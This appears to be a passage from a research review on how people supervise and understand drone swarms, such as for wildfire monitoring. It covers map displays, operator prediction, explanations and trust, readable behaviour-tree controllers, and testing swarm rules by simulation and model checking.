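where ρ is a drone's reliability and φ sets how far it holds to its own view. In the experiments, φ was 0.5 and every ρ was 1. The printed formula then gives half the average of the two beliefs, presumably a slip, because the text elsewhere describes combining maps as taking their mean.

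The operator needs both maps because all beliefs start at 0. A belief of 0 can mean that a drone looked and found no fire, or that no drone has looked. Only the confidence map can distinguish these cases. The combining rule partly loses this distinction because it gives a fresh sighting no more weight than an absence of information. If a drone that has just seen fire in a cell (belief 1) meets one that has never been there (belief 0), both end up with the average, 0.5. Weighting each belief by its confidence would have kept the sighting at 1.

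Divband Soorati and colleagues tested the system with 15 simulated drones, in 15 runs of 1,000 steps each. They measured error by adding up the differences between the belief map and the true situation over all 1,600 cells. With no human intervention, the error began at about 14 and fell as the drones explored. In a second experiment, the disaster moved between steps 150 and 350. The error rose and then fell, but the old location faded slowly from the map, so an incident commander looking at it during that time would have seen fire where there no longer was any.

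The operator can also use the confidence map to steer the drones. Lowering the confidence in an area attracts drones, and raising it keeps them away. This removes the need for a second display, but the map then no longer reflects only the drones' observations. If the operator raises the confidence over a power line to keep drones out, the map shows that area as certain even if no drone has been there. In the experiments, this false confidence lasted for the rest of the run.

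In one test, no-fly zones also blocked messages, and larger zones made the operator's map less accurate. With the largest zones, the map's error barely fell. A ridge might also block messages and make the operator's map of the moor less accurate, even if every drone behind it has an excellent view.

In the last experiment, 15 computer scientists guided the swarm while the disaster moved. In one task they clicked on areas for the swarm to explore, and in the other they selected single drones and sent them to a place. Both methods produced a more accurate map than the swarm did alone, and their accuracy was almost identical. Divband Soorati and colleagues say that selecting individual drones takes far more mental effort, but they give no measurement with that claim. Ahlskog (2024) measured workload in search-and-rescue scenarios and found that an interface guided by a heat map reduced it and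 increased trust.

Divband Soorati and colleagues present the last experiment as a comparison of situation awareness, but they measured how accurate the map on the screen was. An operator can misread an accurate map or be looking elsewhere.

### Signals other than pictures

An operator in a vehicle at the edge of a fire will often look away from the display to use the radio, talk to the commander or look through the windscreen. Sound and touch can still alert them. Roundtree and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that combined colour coding and written messages with speech and vibration during a simulated reconnaissance mission. Operators identified and answered signals with 99.9% accuracy, responded faster and had a lower workload.

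The experiment tested several kinds of signal together, so the result does not show how much the vibration contributed. Vibration can alert an operator that a drone has dropped out, but it can hardly convey how twenty drones are spread over a moor. Vibration would probably work best as a prompt to look at the screen.

### Can people tell what a swarm will do next?

People have to recognise a swarm's behaviour before they can predict it, and they are fairly good at recognising it. Walker showed 72 people videos of 2,048 simulated robots gathering at a point, flocking in one direction or dispersing. Some of the robots moved at random, and their share rose each time a participant named the behaviour correctly. On average, people could still recognise a behaviour when 85% of the robots were moving at random and about 300 were following the rules. Gathering was the easiest to recognise. Several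 participants said they had unfocused their eyes to take in the whole group.

They did worst on the videos in which every robot moved at random, often reporting a behaviour where there was none. An operator might likewise see a search pattern in drones that are drifting.

Walker, Lewis and Sycara tested prediction in a second experiment, published as *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (2016) and detailed in Walker's thesis. Twenty-six people watched 256 robots for 30 seconds at a time and drew on a touch screen where they expected the swarm to end up. The score was the area shared by the drawing and the real swarm, divided by the total area the two covered. Two shapes of equal size that share two thirds of their area would score 50%.

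People who saw every robot scored 50.5% on average, and those who saw only the centre and the two ellipses scored 51.2%, which was not significantly different. The other two displays showed only some of the robots, either up to eight on the edge of the swarm or a larger set spread through it. People who saw these scored 45.5% and 46.9% respectively, significantly worse than with either the full display or the summary. People could therefore tell less from a few real robots than from a summary of all of them, although some participants might have found real robots more natural to watch.

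Gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise, but people predicted it with only 43.1% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for dispersing and 40.0% for flocking. The scoring may explain part of this, because a gathering swarm ends up covering a small area, so a slightly misplaced drawing misses most of it. Even so, an operator may recognise what a swarm is doing but wrongly predict where it will be in half a minute.

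Participants scored equally well with full and summary displays, which suggests that operators with a weak radio link could use a summary. But participants only had to predict a swarm's final shape, not spot a broken robot or a group that had split. Displaying a computed centre also avoids a human bias. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* reports that the direction in which a group seems to be heading skews people's judgement of its centre, even when the group is still.

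### First impressions of a swarm

People also form opinions of a swarm as they watch it. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026) simulated ten small robots that had to find a target area and gather there. They varied the robots' speed, the distance they kept from each other, and how long a robot that knew the target's position kept sharing it before going there. Ninety people watched videos of these teams online and rated how friendly and how capable each team seemed.

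People rated robots that shared information for longer as warmer, and robots that kept further apart as more competent. Speed affected neither rating, although all three settings affected how quickly the team finished. The two ratings were far better than finishing time at predicting which teams people preferred. On a common scale, perceived competence had a weight of 0.92 and perceived warmth 0.74, compared with 0.12 for actual performance.

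A fire service that chooses between two swarms after watching a demonstration could pick the one that spreads out more impressively, even if the other finds the fire sooner. Miyauchi and colleagues recommend designing for these social impressions as well as for performance. For a fire service, it would be safer to show the time to detection on the display to correct a misleading impression.

In a second study, 16 people each steered one of the ten robots. The broad pattern of ratings held, but teams that had scored high on both qualities now scored lower, and teams that had scored low on both scored higher. Miyauchi and colleagues attribute the shift to taking part. Some of it could also be due to chance, because they had selected the teams by their ratings in the first study, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when measured again.

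### When a better picture does not improve decisions

Roundtree and colleagues tested two displays in a task where the operator could influence the drones' decisions. Four groups of 200 simulated drones searched a city for targets of different value, and each group had to choose the best one within its range. The operator could direct more drones to a target, make a group abandon a target or, once 30% of the group supported a target, order the group to move there. One display showed every drone, coloured by what it was doing. The other showed each group as an icon with four parts, and the brightness of each part indicated how many drones were undecided, favoured a target, had committed to one or were moving.

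Operators with the icons chose slightly more valuable targets on average, but the difference was not significant. Those who saw every drone already averaged 90 on a scale from 67 to 100, which left little room for improvement. The drones could also reach decisions themselves, which would have compensated for an operator's poor understanding of the swarm. Roundtree and colleagues still favour the icons, partly because people with different abilities performed about equally well with them. The two displays were tested with different participants at different universities, so differences between the groups may have affected the comparison.

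*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured both awareness and performance to find out how they are related. It involved 31 people and 20 simulated robots, which searched for a target by following a signal that grew stronger as they got closer. Participants received messages about hazards that the robots could not sense. They marked the dangerous cells on a tablet and could push nearby robots along by swiping. The hazards appeared in scattered places, moved about or spread from one cell to its neighbours, as a fire does.

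Each task lasted five minutes. Twice during each one, the screen went blank and participants answered 14 questions, for example about where the robots were and what would happen in the next few seconds. Afterwards they rated their own awareness. Everyone did all three tasks twice. Performance was the distance from the target to the centre of the robots that were still working, so a shorter distance was better.

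In the second round, people who answered more questions correctly also got their robots closer to the target. The correlation between correct answers and distance from the target was −0.61. It was strongest for perceiving the present state (−0.64) and predicting the next one (−0.60), and weaker for understanding (−0.32). With spreading hazards, the case most like a fire, the correlation for prediction was −0.63. Self-rated awareness had no significant correlation with performance, so asking operators how aware they feel is a poor way to choose a display.

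The study has weaknesses. Wattearachchi and colleagues concentrated on the second round partly because it contained more significant correlations, which makes the link look more dependable than it may be. They also report a correlation of −0.51 between measured and self-rated awareness, and interpret it as agreement. If the minus sign is correct, people with higher measured awareness tended to rate their own awareness lower. The performance score also leaves out disabled robots, so an operator could lose half the swarm and still score well if the rest got close.

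Practice improved performance with scattered hazards but worsened it with moving hazards. Between the first round and the second, the median distance to the target fell from 7.8 m to 2.5 m with scattered hazards and rose from 2.4 m to 9.5 m with moving hazards. Participants also found the situation with moving hazards more demanding. Overall measured awareness did not change significantly in either case, so something else must explain the changes in performance, perhaps how participants used what they knew.

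Wattearachchi and colleagues cite a similar case from aviation. Pilots in a new fighter aircraft had better situation awareness than before, but their missions still went less well than they should have, partly because the pilots had not fully adapted their tactics to what they could now see. A fire service that buys a better display for its operator may also benefit less than it should if the commander still asks for an update every 15 minutes, as with a single drone.

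## What should a swarm explain, and when do explanations help?

Suppose ten of the twenty drones on the moor leave the search area and fly east. A good display shows this within seconds, but the incident commander will want to know why they left. An explanation gives the reason for something the swarm did or is about to do, whereas a display shows only the swarm's state.

In a fleet, the planning software can show why those ten drones went east, because a person or program assigned them there. In a swarm, each drone can log what it sensed and did, but no log contains the reason for what the group did. The designer therefore has to choose whether to explain one robot's reasons, the interaction between robots, or the group's goal.

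### Three explanations of one event

Say that drone 7 picked up a warm spot near the road and turned towards it. The operator could receive any of these explanations:

1. One robot's reasons: drone 7 turned east because its camera registered heat there, and drone 12 turned east because most of its neighbours were flying that way.
2. The interaction: drone 7 turned, its neighbours aligned with it and their neighbours followed, until the turn reached a gap too wide for the radios. The ten drones beyond the gap carried on as before.
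3. The group's goal: the swarm's job is to find fires and watch them, and half of it is now on its way to a possible fire.

All three are true. From the first, the operator knows to check drone 7's video to see whether the warm spot is a barn roof. The second shows that nine of the ten drones may have detected nothing themselves, so ten drones flying east do not amount to ten sightings. A commander could act on the third most quickly, but it is also the most likely to mislead, because no drone worked out that a possible fire deserves ten drones. The number depended on where the gap happened to be, and next time all twenty might leave.

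Goals are an even less reliable guide to behavior when the robots have learned their rules by trial and error. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated prey with a penalty for being caught and a small penalty for moving. Nothing in the training rewarded the prey for staying together, yet they formed herds.

To find out why, Mi and colleagues first measured how much each input, such as the position of the nearest predator, contributed to a prey's decisions, and retrained the prey without certain inputs to see whether the herd still formed. They then froze the simulation, placed a virtual prey at every point in the area, and recorded which way the controller would turn it. The resulting map showed that prey head for the line that is equally far from the two nearest predators.

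A similar map of the moor could show the places where a drone would turn towards the road. It would not show how the turn spreads, because the real robots cannot detect the virtual one or react to it. Mi and colleagues developed the method to analyse learned controllers, and an operator would probably need a shorter explanation during a fire.

### What swarm experts would ask

In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) surveyed 26 people who work on swarms, mostly researchers or doctoral students, with just under a quarter working in industry. The participants read about a drone swarm searching for survivors after a hurricane, then saw one failure in which the swarm suddenly stopped on its way and another in which it missed some of the casualties. They wrote down what might have caused each failure and what they would ask to find out.

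Naiseh and colleagues sorted the answers into six categories. The numbers below count mentions, not experts.

| Category | Causes suggested | Questions asked | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between robots | 24 | 18 | How many robots detected the casualties? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Why this route and not another? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurate is the information that the robots exchange? |
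| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why are this many robots searching this area? |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the size of the swarm? |

Almost a third of the questions were about agreement. On the moor, an operator might ask how many of the ten drones have detected heat. The experts blamed communication and hardware 35 times but asked about them only 11 times, so an interface that gives explanations only on request might never mention a likely cause.

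Some questions were contrastive, asking why one thing happened rather than another. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that contrastive explanations helped people identify and correct errors in multi-robot systems. Those explanations drew on the software that allocated tasks, scheduled them and planned the robots' movements. A swarm has no such plans to compare, so to explain why the other ten drones stayed, a program would have to rerun a simulation from the swarm's state at that moment with something changed, such as the width of the gap.

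Several of the experts' answers also seem to describe a fleet. One suggested that the drones had stopped to charge their batteries "according to the initial plan", although Naiseh and colleagues studied only swarms without explicit plans. Perhaps people in the field expect a usable swarm to include some planning.

The experts named three obstacles: explanations take computing time, they take the operator's attention, and they become more complex as the swarm grows. One expert warned that reading an explanation in an emergency could delay the operator's reaction. The experts described the growth in complexity as exponential. Even an explanation that covered only pairs of robots would have to cover 190 pairs with twenty drones and 4,950 with a hundred. The experts therefore wanted summaries, and an experiment by Mualla and colleagues, described by Naiseh and colleagues, gives this some support.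 People in the experiment preferred filtered explanations to full ones or none, and the filtered version also led to more trust and understanding.

The remaining obstacle is soundness, which means that an explanation is true of the system at the moment it is given. If drone 7 has turned back since its last report, an explanation based on that report is out of date. One expert would rather show the operator nothing then.

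The survey recorded experts' opinions and did not test operators. It also asked the experts to debug a failure, which is a developer's task. A firefighter may care less about how much the robots agree than about whether any robot is still watching the road.

### Explanations from several drones at once

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested explanations on people. Their drones are closer to a fleet than a swarm, because each follows its own program of states, such as searching and tracking, and a central service coordinates the air traffic. Each explanation is about a single drone.

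They began by showing recordings of simulated missions to 26 students from a course on drone software. In one kind of event, a drone detected mist and flew lower and slower. In another, it spotted a person and started following them. A box on the screen gave the drone's action, the reason, and the changes to its flight. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students failed to understand or check all of them. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then revised the display:

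- They grouped the description of an event in one box with the video frames on which the drone had based its decision.
- They put a short event–action pair next to the drone on the map, such as the detection of mist and the switch to flying lower and slower.
- They showed the detailed box only when the drone's confidence was low, and otherwise just coloured the border of its status panel.
- They added a blinking icon and text for emergencies in which a person had to take control.

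In the main study, 78 crowd workers without drone expertise each watched one of five 90-second videos, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. Each video froze after an explanation appeared, and participants then described what was happening and answered questions.

Everyone who saw a single drone react correctly to mist understood what it had done and why. Two simultaneous events were harder to follow. Of the crowd workers who saw short explanations, 64% were aware of both events, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed ones. This fits the students' experience of overload, but the evidence is weak. If equal numbers watched each video, each had about sixteen viewers, and the difference is only two or three people. Short explanations did not make the task feel easier, as the median workload score was 86.0 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones.

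The participants also tended to believe explanations that were wrong. In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Crowd workers correctly answered only 23% of the questions about the state of that mission, compared with 62.5% when a single drone had correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed there was a person.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found that an explanation was not enough to make people notice a machine's error. They also conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Their study cannot show this, because every video contained an explanation, so nobody saw the same error without one. People may also have missed the error partly because the picture was unclear, since ten of the fifteen comments about objects being hard to recognise came from people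 who watched the video with the error.

Crowd workers were less likely to check the drones' reports under time pressure. When there was a single event, more than 80% looked at the drone's video or said they wanted to. When one correct and one false report came in at the same time, only about 20% reported looking at both drones' videos. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

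If details appear only when confidence is low, people get just the short message when a drone is confidently wrong. For example, a drone above a hot barn roof may be certain about the heat but wrong that there is a fire. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest also ranking explanations by what could go wrong if the drone is mistaken. They would limit each explanation to four pieces of information, the average number of details that participants reported correctly.

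They also recommend icons and animation over text. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the blinking request for manual control. But the icon and text both blinked, and no group saw text alone, so it is unclear how much the animation contributed.

### The Delft firefighting experiments

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), a thesis from Delft University of Technology, compares kinds of explanation more clearly. In one experiment, 72 people, mostly young and highly educated, worked with a simulated robot to rescue victims from a burning office building. The tasks were based on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with its firefighting robot.

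The robot decided whether it or the person should make each difficult decision. It did this by calculating how morally sensitive the decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, with a formula fitted to people's ratings of similar situations. One decision was whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim. If the temperature was above the safety limit and the victim was far from the source of the fire, the score was

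*M* = 6.47 − 0.05*R*,

where *R* is the number of minutes before the building could collapse. With 40 minutes left, the score is 4.47. A less autonomous version of the robot handed over all decisions above 3.5, so it would leave this one to the person. A more autonomous version handed over only those above 5.0 and would make the decision itself. The person could reverse either choice.

Every participant worked with both versions and saw the score and the options. A third saw nothing else, a third also saw how much each factor contributed to the score, and a third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

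The kind of explanation had no significant effect on trust in the robot's ability or morals. However, people who saw the consequences overrode the robot more often, mainly to make decisions themselves. With the more autonomous version, they did so increasingly as the score rose above about 4.1, a pattern not found in the other two groups. The overall link between explanation and behaviour was weak (0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1), but measuring only trust would not have revealed it.

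It is harder to know whether those overrides were right, because no score marks the correct point for a person to take over. Verhagen's benchmark of 4.2 is only the point at which people in a survey became uncomfortable with a machine deciding. Just 53% of participants noticed a difference between the two versions in how much the robot decided, although one left 71% of the decisions to them and the other 19%.

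In another experiment, Verhagen compared a joystick with a system called TEAMS for controlling a small ground robot whose camera picture was blurred to imitate smoke. TEAMS proposed three destinations, charted the factors behind the best and worst ones, and drove to the one the person chose. The four people who tried both methods liked TEAMS and crashed less often with it (a median of 0.5 crashes instead of 3), but they explored only 37.5% of the rooms with it, compared with 87.5% by joystick. Two of them hardly used the chart.

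Another 26 people only watched videos of the two methods. They rated TEAMS worse for workload, situation awareness and usability, and trusted the two robots about equally. TEAMS added autonomy and explanations together, so we can't tell from either result what effect the explanations had. The disagreement between users and viewers is still a reason for caution about Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's results, because all their participants watched recordings.

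Verhagen studied one person with one robot and names this as a limitation. Explanations of consequences seem the most likely to carry over to a swarm. For example, if ten drones leave, searching the northern slope will take about twice as long, whatever made them leave. A breakdown of the factors behind a drone's decision carries over less well. It could show that drone 12 turned to follow its neighbours, but twenty such charts would not show how the turn spread through the swarm. However, consequences are harder to predict for a swarm. Verhagen knew the tasks and wrote the consequences in advance, whereas a swarm's operator would need a forecast from a simulation, which might be wrong.

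### Do explanations raise trust, and should they?

Explanations often do raise trust. In an earlier experiment by Verhagen, also with 72 people, participants trusted a simulated search-and-rescue agent more when it disclosed or explained what it was doing, with no sign of a higher workload. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports that people who received explanations of a learning agent's behaviour trusted it more and had a lower workload. In both cases, the added trust is useful only if the system deserves it.

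In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what an explanation does after trust has broken down. They had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot that searched the building and helped put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help for 30 seconds because it was evacuating someone, which the players could not see. Half the players learned only that the robot was busy, while the others learned that it had to help someone out of the building first.

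Giving the reason did little to reduce the initial loss of trust. Average trust fell from about 8 out of 10 to 4.74 with the reason and 4.26 without it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.89 with the reason but only 6.21 without it. On a longer questionnaire, however, trust fell by almost the same amount in both groups between the start and end of the session, by 5.8 points with the reason and 6.4 without it.

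Drones that leave their search area may look to an operator like the robot in the game. That robot had a good reason and arguably deserved to regain the players' trust, but the players could not check the reason. A false reason might have worked just as well, though Webb and colleagues did not test that.

People's trust matches a system's reliability when they follow the system where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes measuring this by logging people's decisions before and after they see the system's advice. The two measures are how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their decision when the advice is wrong.

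A hypothetical operator judges a series of heat alerts. In twenty cases the operator is wrong at first and the swarm is right, and in ten the operator is right and the swarm is wrong. Without an explanation, the operator switches to the swarm's answer in ten of the twenty cases and keeps the correct answer in eight of the ten. With a persuasive explanation, the operator switches in eighteen of the twenty and keeps the correct answer in only two of the ten. The number of correct decisions rises from 18 to 20, so the explanation appears to help. But the operator now accepts eight of the swarm's ten mistakes instead of two, and the result is worse overall if one of the additional mistakes is a missed fire by the road.

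People can trust an agent less but more accurately. In another of Verhagen's experiments, 80 people worked with a simulated agent that let them down during a rescue task. Trust later returned to its earlier level except in teams where the person and the agent acted jointly. In those teams, though, trust seemed to follow the agent's actual trustworthiness more closely. Verhagen treats this as initial evidence, but it suggests that operators might learn when to trust a swarm by training with it as well as by reading its explanations.

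A useful message about the ten drones might contain four items: ten drones are flying towards a possible fire by the road; only drone 7 has detected heat, 20 seconds ago; the ten drones still on the slope will need about twice as long to search it; and drone 7's video is available to check. To find out whether this message improves decisions, researchers would have to test it on operators under time pressure, with a real fire in some runs and a hot barn roof in others.

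## Can a swarm's rules be made readable and tested before use?

An explanation given during a fire comes after the drones have changed course. A fire service would prefer to know beforehand what the drones are likely to do, which means reading and testing the controller before sending them to a moor. Some kinds of controller are much easier to read than others.

### Networks, state machines and trees

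A neural network turns sensor readings into motor commands by multiplying and adding numbers. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, used a small network produced by a method named EvoStick as a baseline. It has 24 inputs for obstacles, light, the floor and neighbouring robots, and two outputs that set the wheel speeds. An optimisation program chooses 50 numbers between −5 and 5, which determine how strongly each input affects each wheel. A person could read all 50, but none stands for "search" or "stop", because every input affects both wheels all the time.

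A finite-state machine consists of named states and conditions for leaving them, and the robot is in exactly one state at a time. Francesca and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the robot moves towards its neighbours until it detects a black floor. It then stops, and it starts moving again if the floor turns grey or, at random, with a probability of 0.25 at each 100-millisecond control step. An average stop on a black floor therefore lasts 0.4 seconds. A reader can work out that average by hand, but not how many robots will end up on the black patch.

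A behaviour tree is a branching list of checks and actions, a format that game developers used before roboticists did. Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, describe how it runs. At regular intervals, the top of the tree sends out a signal called the tick. Each check or action that the tick reaches returns success, failure or running (still in progress). The two main kinds of branching point both go through their items in order. A sequence stops at the first item that does not succeed, while a selector stops at the first that does not fail.

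### A behaviour tree for the moor

Suppose each of the twenty drones runs this invented tree. The top node is a selector, so it tries the branches in order of priority. The first three branches are sequences.

1. Keep apart: is another drone within 10 m? → Fly away from it.
2. Deal with heat: is there heat in view that this drone has not ruled out? → Circle it for 10 seconds and look for smoke. → Hover and call all drones in radio range.
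3. Answer a call: is another drone calling? → Fly to it.
4. Search: fly to the nearest ground that has had no recent visit.

The tree ticks once a second. Drone 7 is alone over the eastern slope with nothing in view, so the first three branches fail and the drone searches. Then its heat camera detects a warm spot near the road. At the next tick, the first branch fails again, but the heat check in the second succeeds and the drone starts to circle. Circling returns "running", so the selector stops there and the drone stops searching because the tick no longer reaches the search branch.

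Ten seconds later, the ordinary camera has picked up smoke. The smoke check succeeds, the tick moves on to the last item in the sequence, and drone 7 hovers and calls. At later ticks the smoke check succeeds at once, so the drone keeps calling. Without smoke, the check would have failed, and the drone would have marked the spot as ruled out and gone back to searching.

A firefighter could spot problems in this tree without knowing how to program. Ten seconds may be too short, and an ordinary camera will not find smoke at night. The branches are also in the wrong order. When other drones respond to the call and come within 10 m, the first branch overrides the second, so drone 7 flies away from the fire it has just found. A neural network could have the same flaw, but nobody would know until the drones flew away from a fire.

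### Letting a program find the rules

AutoMoDe, a family of automatic design methods developed largely at IRIDIA, assembles state machines from ready-made parts, so designers do not have to write them by hand. Two of these methods, Vanilla and its successor Chocolate, use six behaviours, such as exploring or moving towards light, and six conditions, such as a black floor or a certain number of neighbours. A machine may have up to four states, with up to four transitions out of each. An optimisation program tests candidate machines in simulation.

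Francesca and colleagues compared these methods with EvoStick and with human designers. Five doctoral students with about two years' experience of swarm robotics each invented a task for 20 small wheeled robots, such as gathering in a shelter or forming the largest possible network. They did not know which methods the study would compare. Each student then programmed two tasks invented by others, one with complete freedom and the other using only AutoMoDe's twelve parts. The students had four hours per task, and the automatic methods had 200,000 simulated runs. The researchers then ran every controller ten times on the real robots without changing it.

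In the first comparison, the students did best when restricted to the twelve parts. Vanilla came next, and both did significantly better than EvoStick and the students with complete freedom. The students had expected the opposite. In a second comparison on the same tasks, Chocolate, which has a better optimisation program, beat both Vanilla and the restricted students.

The neural networks had the most trouble moving from simulation to real robots. In a task that required robots to cover a white square and the edge of a black circle, four of EvoStick's ten runs left at least one of the two with no robots. EvoStick did well, however, when the robots had to form a network. Ligot and colleagues report that, across these studies, EvoStick beats Vanilla and Chocolate in simulation but loses to them in reality. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of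 neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, also note that neural networks typically do worse on real robots than simulations predict. IRIDIA's working hypothesis is that a flexible network adapts too closely to the simulator, while coarse building blocks leave less room for this.

If that is right, a readable controller may perform somewhat worse in simulation but better in the field. The evidence comes from small robots that drove around a flat arena for two minutes, and each method produced only one controller per task. A controller for a firefighting drone would need different parts, which someone would have to choose well.

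*AutoMoDe*, the 2014 paper that introduced the approach, describes its state machines as "naturally human-readable". Francesca and colleagues measured how well the robots did their tasks, but not whether someone new to a state machine could read it and predict what the robots would do.

Ligot and colleagues replaced Chocolate's state machines with behaviour trees made from the same parts. When moved to real robots, the trees performed about as well as the state machines on two tasks, gathering and foraging, and the program needed fewer simulated runs to find good trees. For one of the tasks, though, the trees could not express solutions as complex as those of the state machines. Ligot and colleagues attribute the trees' limited benefit to the parts they were built from. A tree depends on whether its actions succeed or fail, but moving towards neighbours has no natural end, so it never does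 either. The smoke check on the moor has an end, so trees may suit firefighting drones better than they suited these robots.

### Trees that evolve on the robots

In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), Jones, Winfield and colleagues moved the search for rules onto the robots. Nine small robots had to push a frisbee towards one end of a 2 m by 1.5 m arena. Each robot carried a computer that maintained 256 behaviour trees, tested them in simulation, kept the best, and recombined or altered some of the others. The robots also exchanged good trees. Every two minutes during a 16-minute run, each robot loaded the best tree it had found.

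The score was the frisbee's speed in the right direction, as a fraction of a robot's top speed. Over 20 runs, the trees averaged 0.21 in simulation but only 0.085 in the arena during the last two minutes. In four runs, the frisbee on average moved the wrong way during that time. Jones and colleagues found a significant difference in only two runs and attributed the differences in the others to sampling error. A single run is too noisy to show a difference reliably, but an average drop of more than half over 20 runs is unlikely to be chance.

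Jones and colleagues then chose a tree from the run with the highest score in simulation and tried to understand it. It had 134 nodes, many of them redundant, and an automatic simplifier cut it to nine without changing what the robots did. The remaining rules were short enough to put into words. A robot circles anticlockwise until the frisbee comes into view, then turns towards it. Once the frisbee is straight ahead, the robot's compass heading determines whether it pushes and how sharply it turns. Understanding the rules allowed the researchers to adjust four numbers by hand, which raised the average score from 0.27 to 0.30 in 1,000 simulated runs. In a statement from the University of Bristol, Winfield contrasts such trees with deep learning, where it is almost impossible to understand why a system made a particular decision.

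Even a tree of only nine nodes did not show how a group of robots would behave. One robot with this tree often pushes the frisbee in a circle or along an erratic path. When Jones and colleagues simulated two robots, they found that the pair kept the frisbee roughly on course, because when it drifted to one side, the robots changed how they pushed and brought it back. In further simulations, the score rose faster than the number of robots, up to a swarm of seven.

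Rules that robots evolve on board are also hard to test before use. Each robot ran seven controllers in 16 minutes, so an inspector would have had to read up to 63 trees during a single run. A fire service could let its drones search for better rules between missions and load the new rules only after someone has checked them.

### Recovering rules from movements

A swarm's controller is sometimes unavailable, for instance when a neighbouring brigade sends drones whose manufacturer keeps the software secret. In *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors*, Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert (2022) tried to infer a swarm's behaviour tree from its movements. Their program summarises the movements with eight measures, such as the swarm's centre and the average distance to the nearest neighbour. It then evolves trees until a simulated swarm produces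 similar values.

The program was tested on 100 randomly generated trees, each with three actions from a list of nine. Each tree controlled 20 simulated robots for 100 seconds, and the program recovered 75 of the trees exactly. The number fell to 70 for trees with four actions, 57 for trees with five and 43 for trees with six.

The program missed random motion in 22 of the 37 original trees that contained it. In 18 of those 22 cases, it reported collision avoidance instead, probably because robots that try to gather and keep apart at the same time jostle as if at random. An operator who relied on the program's tree in those cases would expect the drones to avoid each other when they had no rule for doing so.

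A real swarm would be much harder. The "video" was a record of positions in a simulation. Choosing three actions from a list of nine gives at most 9³ = 729 trees. All nine actions are movements, so the result could not include a rule such as calling other drones to a fire.

### How a harmless rule empties the moor

In the moor tree, the rule for answering a call can draw every drone to one fire and leave the rest of the moor unwatched, even when all the drones are working properly. Suppose drone 7 finds a fire and calls for help, and the other nineteen drones are all in radio range and have found no heat of their own. All nineteen fly to drone 7, because searching has the lowest priority. A second fire on the western slope could then burn for as long as drone 7 keeps calling.

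A designer might fix this by giving each drone a 15% chance of answering, expecting about three of the nineteen to come (19 × 0.15 = 2.85). But the tree ticks every second, and a drone that doesn't answer at one tick draws again at the next. The chance that a drone is still searching after ten ticks is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, so about fifteen of the nineteen will have left by then. After half a minute, probably all of them will have left.

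If each drone draws only once per fire, the number of helpers *k* follows the binomial formula

P(*k*) = C(19, *k*) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85¹⁹⁻ᵏ,

where C(19, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* drones from nineteen. The average is now 2.85 as intended. The chance that nobody comes is 0.85¹⁹, or 4.6%, about one fire in 22. The chance that eight or more come, which would leave fewer than twelve drones searching, is 0.4%. A fire service might accept the second risk and reject the first, but it would need to know both.

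The tree has only four branches and everyone can read it, yet two versions of the same rule failed. Its readability helps most after a test fails, because the designer can find the line that caused the failure.

### Three ways to check the group

Developers usually test the rules in simulation. They start the swarm hundreds or thousands of times from different positions, with different winds and faults, and count the failures. Simulations can include ridges, radio range and drones that run out of power, but they easily miss rare events. Under the rule of one draw per fire, a hundred runs would miss the case of eight or more helpers about two times in three (0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). After *n* runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is three in a thousand missions after a thousand clean runs. More runs do not help if the simulator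 is wrong or omits something important, such as smoke that blocks the camera.

In model checking, a program goes through every situation that a simplified model of the swarm can reach and calculates whether something bad happens, or how likely it is. The model has to be simplified because twenty drones, each in any of the tree's four branches, have 4²⁰ possible combinations, roughly 1.1 trillion. Recording only how many drones are in each branch reduces this to 1,771.

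*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) recommends such whole-swarm models especially for large swarms, and describes earlier work that checked one with PRISM, a program for probabilistic model checking. For the moor, such a program would calculate the 4.6% and the 0.4% directly, without counting runs. Brambilla and colleagues use model checking to guide the design from the start. Francesca and colleagues note that this approach has worked with up to 20 real robots but requires extensive knowledge of the task.

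The result is only as accurate as the model. A model that only counts drones omits their positions, so it cannot show what happens when half of them are behind a ridge and hear no call. The binomial formula also assumes that every drone can tell when two calls are about the same fire. If three helpers report positions 50 m apart because the smoke has drifted, the remaining drones may take these for new fires and draw again each time, until none are left on the moor. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* criticises earlier formal models because their developers did not use data from actual simulations to make them accurate.

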